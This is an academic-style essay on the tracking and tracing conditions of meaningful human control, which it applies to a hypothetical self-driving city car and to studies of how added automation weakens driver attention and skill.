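# Trade-offs between tracking and tracing requirements in the design of autonomous systems

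## Tracking and tracing, and how they become design requirements

Autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars and armed drones, choose and carry out actions with little direct human intervention. Such a system meets the standard of meaningful human control when people remain morally responsible for what it does, even if nobody steers it from moment to moment. The most influential philosophical account of this standard has two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Under the tracing condition, its behaviour must lead back to at least one person who understands the system and can answer for it. Engineers have to translate both conditions into requirements they can build and test, and a requirement that serves one condition may make the other harder to meet.

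### The responsibility gap

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, traces its prominence to the British campaign group Article 36, which used it in reports and policy papers from 2013 onwards. Suppose an armed drone, once launched, picks its own targets and kills civilians by mistake. The commander did not choose the target, the programmer did not launch the drone, and a drone cannot bear blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning that no human can fairly be held responsible for the harm. Autonomous cars can also create responsibility gaps. In 2016 a driver died after his car, running in autonomous mode, misclassified a large white truck as part of the sky.

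Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) explain in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* why keeping a human "in the loop" is not a sufficient remedy. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is present and has a causal effect, but lacks the information or the options to influence what matters. A better-placed operator may still misjudge what the machine can do, or be unable to react properly in the circumstances. Criminal guilt usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so a rule that simply names the operator as responsible could be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

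### Guidance control and the tracking condition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account of control on a theory of everyday responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. The theory is compatibilist, which means it holds that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes. Its central notion is guidance control, which has two conditions. First, the mechanism that produces a person's decision must be moderately responsive to reasons. When there are strong reasons to act or to refrain, it must recognise them and lead to the right behaviour across a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. Second, the mechanism must be the person's own.

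An agoraphobic who knows that someone in the street needs help and agrees that helping is right, but cannot leave the house, fails the first condition, responsiveness to reasons. A brainwashed person fails the second, ownership, because their behaviour responds to someone else's reasons. For Fischer and Ravizza, owning a mechanism means seeing that one's decisions affect the world and that others may react morally to them, and basing both beliefs on appropriate evidence. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision.

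Fischer and Ravizza were concerned with mechanisms within one person's mind. The 2018 account extends the mechanism to include the machines through which people act and the other people who build and run those machines. A car's software and sensors are then part of the process by which people drive, and we can ask whether the whole process responds to reasons.

The word "responds" needs a more precise definition, which the account takes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Its example is a viewer who sees Roger Federer about to beat Rafael Nadal in a Wimbledon final and goes to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster switches to the previous year's final, which Federer won. The viewer comes back, sees a match point, turns off the set and concludes that Federer is champion. Play resumes and Federer does win. The viewer's belief is true and well grounded, but it is not knowledge,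 because the viewer would have believed the same thing had Federer lost. Nozick therefore adds two conditions to truth and belief: the person would not believe the proposition if it were false, and would believe it if it were true.

Applying the same test to a machine means checking what it would do if circumstances were different. An image classifier may distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error and still fail the test if it relies on the snow behind most of the wolves. It would then label a husky in the snow as a wolf. Good results on the available cases are therefore weak evidence of tracking, and stronger evidence comes from varying the cases. Probabilistic systems, such as those built with machine learning, can pass the test, but someone has to decide how reliable they must be for their purpose.

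Tracking in the full sense requires a system to follow the facts and to change its behaviour when the moral reasons of the relevant people change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a decision-making system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software or machinery separate a person from the final effect. Engineers must therefore build a system that responds to these reasons and be able to prove that it does.

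The definition requires the system to follow human reasons but does not specify whose. A system may therefore satisfy it without following its operator at every moment, provided that it sufficiently follows the relevant reasons of designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers. Under the more specific position proposed for automated driving, the car should always comply with the traffic rules that society sets through its public authorities, and sometimes with unwritten conventions that serve road users, but possibly not with an individual driver's own interpretation of those rules.

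Because the definition of tracking leaves open which reasons are relevant, two people who accept it can still disagree about whether a given system meets it. The paper describes a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway, for military advantage. It argues that the weapon satisfies tracking because it responds to the (wrong) reasons of the person who deploys it, and infers that meaningful human control is necessary for good conduct but does not guarantee it. Yet if the laws of war are the relevant reasons, the same weapon fails. The result depends on who chooses the relevant reasons, so a design team cannot test for tracking until it has written them down.

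### The tracing condition

The second condition derives from ownership. Responsibility can ordinarily lead back to an earlier moment. For example, a drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car at the time of the crash, but was capable when choosing to drink. When a machine is involved, responsibility may also lead back to another person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots whose aircraft carry collision-avoidance systems. A pilot has a duty to check beforehand whether the cockpit will allow the right action in an emergency, and one who neglects the check may be responsible for a collision that can no longer be avoided in the air. But the pilot also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed, responsibility may pass to that person. Designers must not make the pilot's check impossible or unduly difficult.

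The condition itself says that a system's actions must lead back to a "proper moral understanding" held by somebody who designs the system or interacts with it. At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must meet both of these sub-conditions:

- (a) the person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world;
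- (b) the person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally because of those effects and because of the role they occupy.

The person may be a designer, a deployer or a user, so tracing need not lead to the system's operator. But the same person must meet both (a) and (b). For example, a weapon's programmers might know exactly how limited it is but feel no responsibility for its use, because they consider deployment the commanders' business. The commanders might accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. There is then a responsibility gap, even though all the needed understanding exists somewhere in the organisation. A familiar version of this case has a car manufacturer in place of the programmers and drivers in place of the commanders.

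The phrase "in a position to understand" in the definition is loose enough that it arguably covers a driver who received the car's manual and never opened it. But the same article also says that a system may escape meaningful human control when commanders do not perceive its actions as their own, regardless of the law, and that tracing requires people who are capable of preventing bad outcomes and motivated to do so. This stricter reading fits the definition's purpose better. It is also much harder to design for, because a manufacturer then has to find out what drivers actually understand and whether they can do their part.

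Meaningful human control requires both tracking and tracing, and exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other. A machine that does not track reasons is not under meaningful human control, however well it performs its task. The same is true of a machine that is highly responsive to reasons but whose behaviour cannot be traced to any person's understanding.

### Near and distant reasons

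"Relevant human reasons" is a broad category, so later work sorts these reasons by how closely they bear on a system's behaviour. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) credits this proximity scale to Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio. Proximal reasons are immediate intentions, such as to brake or to steer right. Distal reasons are more general aims and norms. They are usually more complex and reach further ahead in time, and they shape behaviour through the proximal ones. A car may move to the right because the driver intends to steer right, wants to leave the motorway, or is going home, and all three explanations can be true together. Reasons that belong to society, such as traffic law and the safety of bystanders, are more distal still.

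The 2016 crash shows why the distinction matters. The car would have slowed if the driver had braked in time, so it was responsive enough at the proximal end, but it was not responsive to the driver's more general wish to arrive alive. A machine can therefore follow every movement of the controls and still fail at tracking, and better automation may repair that failure. Outside traffic, Umbrello (2020) notes in *Meaningful Human Control over Smart Home Systems* that a home assistant that carries out each request for more heat can go against the household's longer-term aim of efficiency, or the law on saving energy.

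The scale orders reasons from proximal to distal, but it does not determine which should take priority. A designer can build that priority into the system. One simple policy is to follow the most proximal reason unless it conflicts with a more distal one. The driver then chooses the route, and the law caps the speed. Reversing the priority would give the driver more freedom and pedestrians less protection.

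### From a value to a requirement

Engineers have to translate a phrase like "responsiveness to society's reasons" into something they can test in a car, such as a sensor range or a speed. The usual tool is the value hierarchy, which the Dutch philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel introduced in *Translating values into design requirements* (2013). In its basic form it is a diagram with three levels, each of which may have sublevels. In *Design for values* (2024), van de Poel describes values as the most general statements of what is morally desirable, norms as what it means to respect a value in a particular context, and design requirements as the specific demands that guide the design work.

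The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) illustrates the method with a henhouse example from one of van de Poel's lectures. The value is animal welfare, and one norm under it is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirements under that norm are at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65 per cent of the area.

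A team can also build the diagram from the bottom up, by asking what each requirement is for. The links are not deductive in either direction. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) stresses, following van de Poel, that lower levels do not follow deductively from higher ones and that every translation depends on its context. The idea of welfare, for example, does not determine whether the figure should be 450 or 600.

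Logic does not determine how a value is translated into norms and requirements, so the translation has to be judged by other criteria. Verdiesen reports van de Poel's criteria for the two steps. A norm should be an appropriate and sufficient response to the value. A requirement should be more specific than its norm about where it applies, what it aims at and which actions achieve the aim. Van de Poel's lecture slides, which share the chapter's title, *Design for values*, add a test of whether the finished hierarchy is adequate, which is whether a product that meets the requirements counts as respecting the value. In the henhouse example, a design might meet the criteria for both steps, and its adequacy could still be questioned. A member of the lecture audience asked whether anyone who cares about animal welfare should be designing a battery cage at all, and van de Poel acknowledged that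 his approach does not cover the question of what to design.

Designers must first decide what the value means, a step Van de Poel calls conceptualisation. The Delft institute's report criticises the three-level diagram for omitting this step. The criticism is fair, and it applies quite strongly to human control. Some writers on weapons insist that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Applied to cars, that conception would require a driver to approve every manoeuvre. Verdiesen objects to the term itself and prefers "oversight", partly because control in engineering and in the armed forces usually means the capacity to cause or prevent an outcome directly, which nobody has over an autonomous weapon after launch. The hierarchy that follows starts from the 2018 conception, and a different conception would probably lead to different requirements.

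### A hierarchy for a city car

A hypothetical car drives itself on city streets with a 30 km/h speed limit. A driver sits at the wheel and has to take over when the car reaches a limit of its abilities. In the diagram, meaningful human control is the value at the top, and tracking and tracing form the level below it.

The tracking branch starts with a choice of reasons. The design team gives priority to two societal reasons, traffic law and the safety of pedestrians, and lets the driver's wishes decide the destination and the route. Traffic law leads quickly to requirements: keep to the limit, stop at red lights, give way at marked crossings. Pedestrian safety needs some arithmetic. A car that travels at speed *v*, reacts after a time *t* and brakes with deceleration *a* comes to a halt after a distance

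*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*.

With a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the city car needs about 10 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 5.4 metres from 20 km/h. The team doubles the larger figure for safety and requires the sensors to detect a pedestrian from 20 metres away. Where parked vans block the view, no sensor can achieve that range, so the requirement limits speed instead, and the car must always be able to stop within the distance its sensors cover. With a clear view of 6 metres, it can travel at about 20 km/h at most.

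The team can then use Nozick's conditionals to design its tests. It has to vary the light, the clothing and the background, as with the husky in the snow, because a car that stops for every pedestrian on a sunny test track may not do so in other conditions. It also has to include streets with no pedestrians, because a car that brakes for shadows is not tracking pedestrians either.

On the tracing branch, the team first has to name the person who will meet both sub-conditions. It picks the driver, the conventional choice but not the only possible one. Sub-condition (a) leads to a display, training and a requirement on attention, because a driver who understood the car last month may not know what it is doing now. Operator awareness is the driver's current understanding of what the system is doing, what it cannot do and what it may require of the driver. Sub-condition (b) leads to an explicit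 acceptance of the role and a record of events.

| Condition | Norm | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | The car complies with traffic law | Never exceed 30 km/h; stop at red lights; give way at marked crossings |
| Tracking | The car does not endanger pedestrians | Detect a pedestrian from 20 metres in at least 999 of 1,000 varied test approaches, by day and by night |
| Tracking | The car does not endanger pedestrians | Drive slowly enough to stop within the visible distance (20 km/h for a view of 6 metres) |
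| Tracing (a) | The driver knows what the car can and cannot do | Four hours of training and a passed test before the automated mode unlocks |
| Tracing (a) | The driver knows what the car is doing now | A display of the current mode, the road users detected and the next known limit |
| Tracing (a) | The driver can act when needed | A warning after 3 seconds with eyes off the road; takeover within 5 seconds of an alert |
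| Tracing (b) | The driver accepts responsibility for supervising the car | Instruction on the driver's duties, and confirmation of the role before each trip |
| Tracing (b) | Others can establish who had which task | A record of the 30 seconds before every takeover, hard braking or collision |

The speed, takeover time and detection range have to be consistent with one another. At 30 km/h the car covers almost 42 metres in the 5 seconds the driver has to take over, more than twice the detection range. A driver who reacts only at the end of that period cannot save a pedestrian whom the car first detects at 20 metres. The takeover requirement therefore suits limits that the car can foresee, such as roadworks ahead, and the car has to handle emergencies itself.

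The adequacy test is harder to meet in the lower half of the table than in the upper half. If the car passes its detection and speed tests under varied conditions, there is a reasonable case that it respects the safety of pedestrians. A touchscreen confirmation is weaker evidence that drivers understand their role, since they can tap a box without taking in the text. The event record serves accountability by helping investigators settle who was supposed to be doing what, but it cannot show that the driver understood this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven address this difficulty, writing that designing for tracing requires social and psychological research into whether drivers are able and motivated to do what the design expects of them. It may also require new forms of training and licensing, which fall outside the design of the vehicle.

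### How recent work derives requirements

Researchers have since tried to replace this case-by-case construction with general procedures. Calvert's framework is the broadest, meant for any autonomous system. Calvert reviewed work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, compared meaningful human control with related concepts, and derived nine principles, two of which are tracking and tracing. The others include distinguishing proximal from distal control, involving a broad range of stakeholders, defining clear roles for people and machines that share control, and providing redundancy, meaning built-in safeguards in case control fails.

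The framework arranges the people and organisations around a technology on three levels. The level closest to operation holds the technology, its user and any remote supervisor. The next holds designers and manufacturers, user training and the surrounding environment, and the outermost holds government, regulators and society. A team that applies the framework identifies these sub-systems, works out who can exert control at close range and who at a distance, and then works through tracing and tracking in turn. Influence continues after the product is on the road, because drivers learn from experience, manufacturers can send software updates and regulators can change the rules.

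For tracing, Calvert gives usable instructions. The team draws the chain of control from each person to the machine, assesses whether that person has the knowledge and ability to exert control, adds certification such as a licence where needed, and looks for someone or something that can step in if a link fails. For the city car, this would produce most of the lower half of the table. Calvert gives much less guidance on tracking. The technical design that would make a system follow human reasons is outside the framework's scope, and teams are left to do the hard part themselves, which is defining and validating the relevant reasons for each system.

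Other researchers have started to work out the tracking condition in more detail. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) uses it as the basis for guidelines on how automated vehicles should behave in routine situations where the right course is unclear. *CARE-Drive* (2026) turns it into a behavioural test for vision language models, which process images and text together and which developers are trying out as drivers. The test, which resembles Nozick's conditionals, checks whether a model's driving decisions respond in a systematic and interpretable way to explicitly stated human reasons.

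On the human side, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a driving-simulator study of overtaking on a two-lane road, in which the researchers combined measures of behaviour with drivers' own sense of control. The paper also cites Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who used the two conditions to derive four properties that designers can act on.

Calvert's framework gives no guidance for cases where the two conditions conflict. It aims to establish both and then improve them through better technology, training and rules, but it develops the tracing and tracking requirements separately. A team that followed it for the city car would end up with two lists, each defensible by itself. If a software change improved pedestrian detection but left the driver with less to do and less reason to watch the road, the framework would help the team see who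 was affected, but it has no step for deciding whether to make the change.

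## What makes two requirements conflict

A team that has to weigh better pedestrian detection against the driver's attention may call this a conflict of values, and van de Poel has defined that term precisely enough for them to check. On his definition, a value conflict exists when three conditions hold:

- A designer has to choose between at least two options, and at least two values are relevant to the choice.
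- The option that is best by one value differs from the option that is best by another.
- No value outranks all the others. One value outranks another if any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other, however large.

If every value favoured the same option, the designer could choose it. If one value outranked the rest, the designer could rank the options by that value and use the others to break ties.

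### Value conflicts and moral dilemmas

Van de Poel illustrates the definition with car seat belts. The designer cares about safety and about freedom, meaning the driver's uninfluenced choice whether to wear the belt. A traditional belt leaves that choice to the driver, and some drivers forget the belt or find it unpleasant. An automatic belt prevents the car from starting until the driver has fastened it. A third system makes an irritating noise while the belt is undone. The automatic belt is best for safety, the traditional belt is best for freedom, and the third system is between them on both. Few people would give up all freedom for the tiniest gain in safety, or the reverse, so the designer faces a value conflict.

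A moral dilemma is a harsher situation, which the philosopher Bernard Williams described as one in which a person ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. The seat belt designer would face a dilemma if they ought to install the automatic belt because it is the safest, and also ought to install the traditional belt because it leaves drivers the most freedom. Van de Poel gives two reasons to doubt that the designer is in this position. First, what someone ought to do depends on everything relevant to the choice, so it cannot follow from safety alone or freedom alone unless one outranks the other. Second, the two "ought" statements assume that designers must always maximise value, when a good enough result may be morally sufficient. A designer who installs the belt with the warning noise has made a difficult choice but may not have violated any obligation.

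A value conflict becomes a dilemma if there are moral obligations on both sides and no option meets them all. Suppose morality required a level of protection that only the automatic belt provides, and also forbade manufacturers to stop people from starting their own cars. The designer would then fail to meet one obligation whichever belt they chose.

The obligations for the city car are mostly conditional. If a company puts the car on the street, the car must not endanger pedestrians and somebody must be able to answer for it. A company that cannot achieve both can avoid violating either obligation by not building the car. It would face a dilemma only if it also had a duty to build the car. Someone who expects automated cars to prevent many deaths might argue separately for such a duty.

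### Four kinds of clash

People may have any of four problems in mind when they say that tracking and tracing conflict, and the problems need different remedies.

The most serious conflict would be a contradiction between the tracking and tracing conditions themselves. No possible system could then satisfy both, and design work on meaningful human control would be pointless. The definitions do not suggest a contradiction, since tracking concerns the system's behaviour and tracing concerns a person's understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that higher levels of autonomy can and should go together with human control and responsibility. They also point out that designers can change the road as well as the car. With separate lanes for automated vehicles, a car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians would not encounter them. If the city car drove at walking pace in such a lane,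 it would face few morally difficult situations, and a trained driver could understand everything it did. Few people would want to buy this car, but one possible system that meets both conditions is enough to rule out a contradiction.

Requirements can still conflict under present technology. Suppose the team has two versions of the software for crossings hidden behind parked vans. The first alerts the driver well before each crossing and hands over control, while the second slows the car and handles the crossing itself. Assume that the second version gives way to pedestrians more reliably, but that drivers who use it gradually stop following what the car is doing. With today's sensors, displays and drivers, the team cannot have both the more reliable car and the more attentive driver, though a better display might one day make both possible.

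Two requirements can compete for time or money even when neither undermines the other. If the team has 200,000 euros left, it might be able to buy either a better night camera, which would improve tracking, or a longer training course for drivers, which would improve tracing. With 400,000 euros it would buy both. The choice still meets all three of van de Poel's conditions, because there are two options, each is best by a different value, and neither value outranks the other. His definition therefore covers competition for money as well, so it is too broad to identify a tracking–tracing conflict by itself.

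Finally, human reasons can conflict with one another within tracking. A late driver wants to do 45 km/h where the law allows 30. The city car's designers have settled this case by ranking traffic law above the driver's wishes, but other cases are harder. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, interviewed experts on automated driving and studied the case of a car overtaking a cyclist. The experts justified a single manoeuvre by several reasons. They put the safety of vulnerable road users such as cyclists first, and accepted some flexibility about traffic rules when the situation called for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the car to always follow traffic rules, so a team that followed them might program the car differently.

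Suryana also developed a method for choosing between possible paths for the car. It weights the reasons of everyone affected and penalises any path for which someone's reasons count for nothing. A car could use this method to pass a cyclist considerately even if no one understood how it had chosen its path. The method helps with conflicts within tracking, but it does not provide the person that tracing requires.

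Of these four problems, only the conflict under present technology is a tracking–tracing conflict. A tracking requirement and a tracing requirement conflict if, with present technology and all the money and time the team could use, doing better on one still makes the other harder to meet. The two versions of the software for hidden crossings pass this test. The camera and the training course fail it, because a larger budget removes the problem. The speeding driver also fails it, because the choice between 45 and 30 km/h does not in itself change what anyone understands or can answer for. A contradiction between the conditions would pass the test, but it would also persist under every future technology, and the slow car in its own lane shows that there is no such contradiction.

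Real cases can combine several of these problems. A car that overrules its driver settles a conflict within tracking, but if the driver then loses interest in supervising the car, this solution creates a conflict with tracing.

### Two necessary conditions that come in degrees

Tracking and tracing are both necessary, so doing well on one cannot make up for failing the other, just as a high mark in the theory exam does not earn a driving licence for someone who fails the practical. If a team scored each condition from 0 to 1 and added the results, it would wrongly rank a car with 1.00 for tracking and 0 for tracing above a car with 0.45 for each, even though nobody could answer for the first car.

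Both conditions can also be met to different degrees. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for a system to track the relevant reasons on enough occasions, and they expect the required level to depend on the setting. For example, a service robot in healthcare should respond more readily to signs of a user's distress than one in a shop. People's understanding of a system also varies. One driver may know that the car has trouble in heavy rain, while another also knows how early it will ask for help. One proposition accompanying Suryana's dissertation is that nobody will ever hear a system described as fully under meaningful human control. If that is right, designers can always improve on at least one of the conditions.

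This combination makes conflicts between tracking and tracing unusually awkward. Better tracking cannot bring a design under control while it is below the minimum for tracing. Once a design meets both minimums, a team may reasonably accept slightly less tracking for much more tracing, or the reverse. An employer makes a similar trade-off when choosing between two licensed drivers, one of whom did better on the theory test and the other on the practical test.

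The minimums also affect van de Poel's condition that no value outranks the others. Suppose one car reaches both minimums and another falls short on tracing. The second may be far better at tracking, but only the first is under meaningful human control, so it is the better choice as far as control is concerned. If one car falls short on tracing and the other on tracking, neither is under meaningful human control. In the strict sense, the two conditions produce a value conflict only among designs that reach both minimums. The account of meaningful human control gives no figure for either minimum, so a design team must set both before it can tell whether it has to balance two acceptable designs or reject one of them.

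### Can one value conflict with itself?

In the city car's hierarchy, tracking and tracing both belong to a single value. A critic could object that they therefore cannot form a value conflict, since van de Poel's definition requires at least two values. On this view, the team only has to determine which design gives people the most meaningful control, and any difficulty in doing so is a problem of measurement.

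Van de Poel's own account offers a reply, because he argues that values as such are too general to guide a choice between designs. Designers translate their values into more concrete requirements, called specifications, and compare options by those. In practice, conflicts arise between these specifications, and two specifications of the same value can favour different options. For example, hens that can go outdoors have more freedom to behave naturally, but foxes can reach them more easily. Natural behaviour and protection from predators are both part of animal welfare, so even a farmer who cares only about welfare has to choose between them.

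The account of meaningful human control establishes only that tracking and tracing are both necessary. It doesn't say how much of one makes up for a loss of the other, so even with perfect measurements, the team can't use it to rank designs that reach both minimums. The objection would be stronger if the account did specify this, because the team could then calculate which design offers the most control, and any remaining difficulty would be one of measurement.

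One could also reply that the two conditions serve different values. On this view, tracking serves safety, and tracing serves accountability, which means being identifiable as the person or body that must explain an outcome and bear its consequences. This would satisfy van de Poel's definition, but the conditions correspond only loosely to these values. Tracking does not ensure safety, because a system can track the reasons of someone who wants to do harm, as the case of the unlawful weapon showed. Tracing also serves safety, because it requires people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. The appeal to specifications is the better reply, and it is useful in practice because when two specifications conflict, designers can look for another defensible translation of the same value that avoids the conflict.

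### Three designs for the city car

The design team now considers three versions of the city car. Design A assists the driver, who supervises it constantly. Design B drives itself, with the driver on call to take over when it reaches a limit, so it is the closest to the car in the earlier hierarchy. Design C is driverless, and its operator, the person who uses or supervises the car while it runs, is normally just a passenger.

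The designs correspond roughly to the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels of driving automation. Calvert describes levels 1 and 2, which include design A, as shared control, and level 3, which corresponds to B, as supervised autonomy, although B's driver supervises less closely than A's. At levels 4 and 5, which correspond to C, the system has full operational control, and people at most monitor it from a distance.

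The scores in the following table are invented. They run from 0 to 1, and the tracing scores count only the operator.

| Design | What the operator does | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: driver assistance | Supervises constantly | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| B: automation with the driver on call | Takes over when the car asks | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| C: driverless car | Travels as a passenger | 0.96 | 0.40 |

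The tracking score would measure the share of a fixed set of difficult street situations in which the car and its driver, if it has one, do what traffic law and pedestrian safety require. The set might include hidden crossings, low sun, children between parked cars, and harmless shadows that the car should not brake for. These situations are much harder than ordinary traffic, so a score of 0.90 does not mean that the car makes a mistake on one street in ten.

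The tracing score would be the share of randomly chosen moments at which the operator meets both sub-conditions. Examiners could pause a simulated trip and ask what the car is doing, what it cannot do and what it may require of the operator. They would also ask what others could rightly hold the operator responsible for. To pass at that moment, the operator would have to answer both groups of questions correctly. The 0.95 for design A assumes that the driver actually supervises constantly. B and C score lower because their operators are less involved in the driving and have less reason to follow it.

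Suryana's results support using different methods for the two scores. In a driving simulator, data such as steering forces and reaction times gave some information about tracking when researchers examined particular events, such as overtaking. The same data did not reliably show how responsible drivers felt, so a tracing score requires asking people. Drivers' impressions are an incomplete guide to tracking, however. Users of partially automated cars did not necessarily feel less safe when the car failed to brake or change lanes as they expected, if the situation did not seem dangerous. A tracking score based on how safe drivers felt could therefore miss such failures.

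Calvert describes an attempt to quantify tracing, a cascade model that evaluates how far each person involved in automated driving can exert meaningful control. The model rates people on several aspects, including their understanding of the car and of their own moral responsibility. It keeps the best rating for each aspect, and the lowest of these limits the final score. A strong result on one aspect cannot make up for a weak result on another, which fits the definition of tracing. But the best ratings may belong to different people. An engineer who understands the car perfectly and a driver who fully accepts responsibility could together produce a high score, although neither meets both sub-conditions. Scoring a single operator avoids this problem but ignores everyone else who might satisfy tracing.

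To exclude other kinds of conflict, assume that the team has ample money, has built each design as well as present technology allows, and tests all three against the same societal reasons. Any remaining differences come from the designs themselves. C is best on tracking and A is best on tracing, so the team faces a value conflict if all three reach both minimums. If C falls short on tracing, the conflict remains between A and B, because B is better on tracking and A is better on tracing. The conflict disappears only if at most one design reaches both minimums.

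Moving from A to B raises the tracking score by 0.10 and lowers the tracing score by 0.25. Moving from B to C raises tracking by 0.06 and lowers tracing by 0.30. The tracking score counts street situations, while the tracing score counts moments of an operator's understanding. Nothing so far establishes that a hundredth on one scale is worth a hundredth on the other, so these figures alone don't show that either move loses more than it gains.

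## How added autonomy can weaken tracing

The city car's invented scores rise on tracking and fall on tracing from design A to design C, and there are reasons to expect a similar pattern in real systems. To respond to traffic law and pedestrian safety without help, a car has to handle more situations itself, so the driver no longer has to look, steer or decide in them. The driver then has less reason to pay attention, gets less practice, and has a more complicated machine to understand and less sense that the car's actions are their own. Engineers and managers have also made many of the decisions the driver used to make, so more people contribute to each outcome.

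These changes can make it harder for a person to understand the system and its effects (sub-condition (a) of tracing) or to understand that others may rightly hold that person responsible (sub-condition (b)). The evidence is much stronger for (a).

### Less to do, less attention

A driver who steers by hand has to watch the road because a lapse has consequences within seconds, whereas one who supervises a reliable car gets home safely on almost every trip even without watching. This weakens (a), particularly operator awareness. The driver may remember from training that the car has trouble with low sun but not notice that the sun is low.

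Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have measured this effect for decades. In 2014 a team pooled 18 experiments from fields such as aviation and process control, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The team divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine has a higher degree of automation if it takes over later stages, or more of the work within a stage. The team ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and calculated how strongly the ranking correlated with the results, from −1 to 1. A negative figure means that the measured result tended to fall as automation increased.

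| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness (people's grasp of what was happening) | −0.29 |
| Workload as people reported it | −0.24 (not statistically significant) |

The harm was most likely when a machine went beyond analysing information to choosing actions. The two versions of the city car's software for hidden crossings differ in this respect, since only the second decides for itself to slow down.

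*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) supports the same boundary with an experiment using a simulated weapon. The computer either did the whole job or only found and identified the target, leaving the weapon's release to the pilot. Pilots who kept that final decision responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots under full automation.

Eleven of the 18 experiments measured awareness, and their results were mixed. Awareness fell with more automation in five, rose in two and did not change in four, and the pooled average only just reached statistical significance. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that researchers can use such experiments to predict how people will perform in complex work settings, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. This is a reason to look at studies of driving itself.

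Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies that compared manual driving with partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. With the automation on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things, such as texting or adjusting the radio, but their mental workload did not differ significantly from when they drove manually.

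The workload result complicates the idea that drivers stop watching because they have too little to do. They may fill the spare time with other tasks, keeping their total effort the same, or supervising a machine may itself be tiring. Either way, they give the road less attention. Vasta and Biondi left out cars that do not need constant supervision, so their findings apply most directly to design A. The driver of design B has even less to do and may well look away more.

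Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a motorway simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to do so. Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that drivers reacted faster in urgent situations, but more slowly if they were holding a device or looking at another task. The city car's driver has 5 seconds to take over. That may be enough for someone who is watching the road, but if a driver needs 26 seconds, a car moving at 30 km/h travels more than 200 metres in that time.

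### What Tesla drivers report

*Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain when drivers' attention falls. It draws on 99 interviews with Tesla owners who had both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. They mostly described using Autopilot on motorways. Full Self-Driving Beta did more, including turns and junctions on city streets. Drivers had to supervise both systems constantly.

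The researchers judged tracing by whether drivers kept their hands on the wheel, stayed alert, were ready to intervene and accepted responsibility. Thirty-nine drivers said they kept both hands on the wheel and 13 said they kept one. Twenty-six said their alertness depended on which system was on, and 28 said the same about their readiness to intervene. They were generally more alert with Full Self-Driving Beta.

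Drivers watched the system that did more, which seems to contradict the idea that autonomy lowers attention. But their explanations suggest they were responding to how reliable each system seemed. One driver was less prepared to intervene with Autopilot because it had made fewer mistakes, and the researchers found that drivers became less ready to intervene as their confidence grew. If perceived reliability explains the difference, a car that does a lot but does it badly may keep its driver alert, and attention will fall once engineers fix the faults.

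In the same interviews, lane keeping was one of the features that most consistently met the expectations of both drivers and the manufacturer, and some drivers said they no longer paid close attention to their position in the lane. Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent, and some drivers complained that the car braked for obstacles that did not exist. It was sensible for these drivers to hand over the part of the task that the car did well, but it means that better tracking can itself reduce awareness.

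Other factors could explain the difference between the two systems. City streets demand more attention than motorways. Tesla had also chosen the beta users partly by their safety scores and had warned them that the car might do the wrong thing at the worst time. Some drivers said that automation made them more attentive because they could watch the surrounding traffic instead of the lane markings. The studies that Vasta and Biondi pooled suggest that most drivers use at least some of the freed attention for something other than the road, though these drivers may be exceptions.

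### Skills fade without practice

Loss of driving skill indirectly weakens sub-condition (a), even though (a) requires only understanding and not the ability to drive well. People often use the same skill to do a task and to judge whether a machine is doing it properly. A driver who no longer has a good sense of how early to brake near a school may not notice that the car is braking too late. Loss of skill also directly weakens tracing on the stricter reading, which requires people who are capable of preventing bad outcomes.

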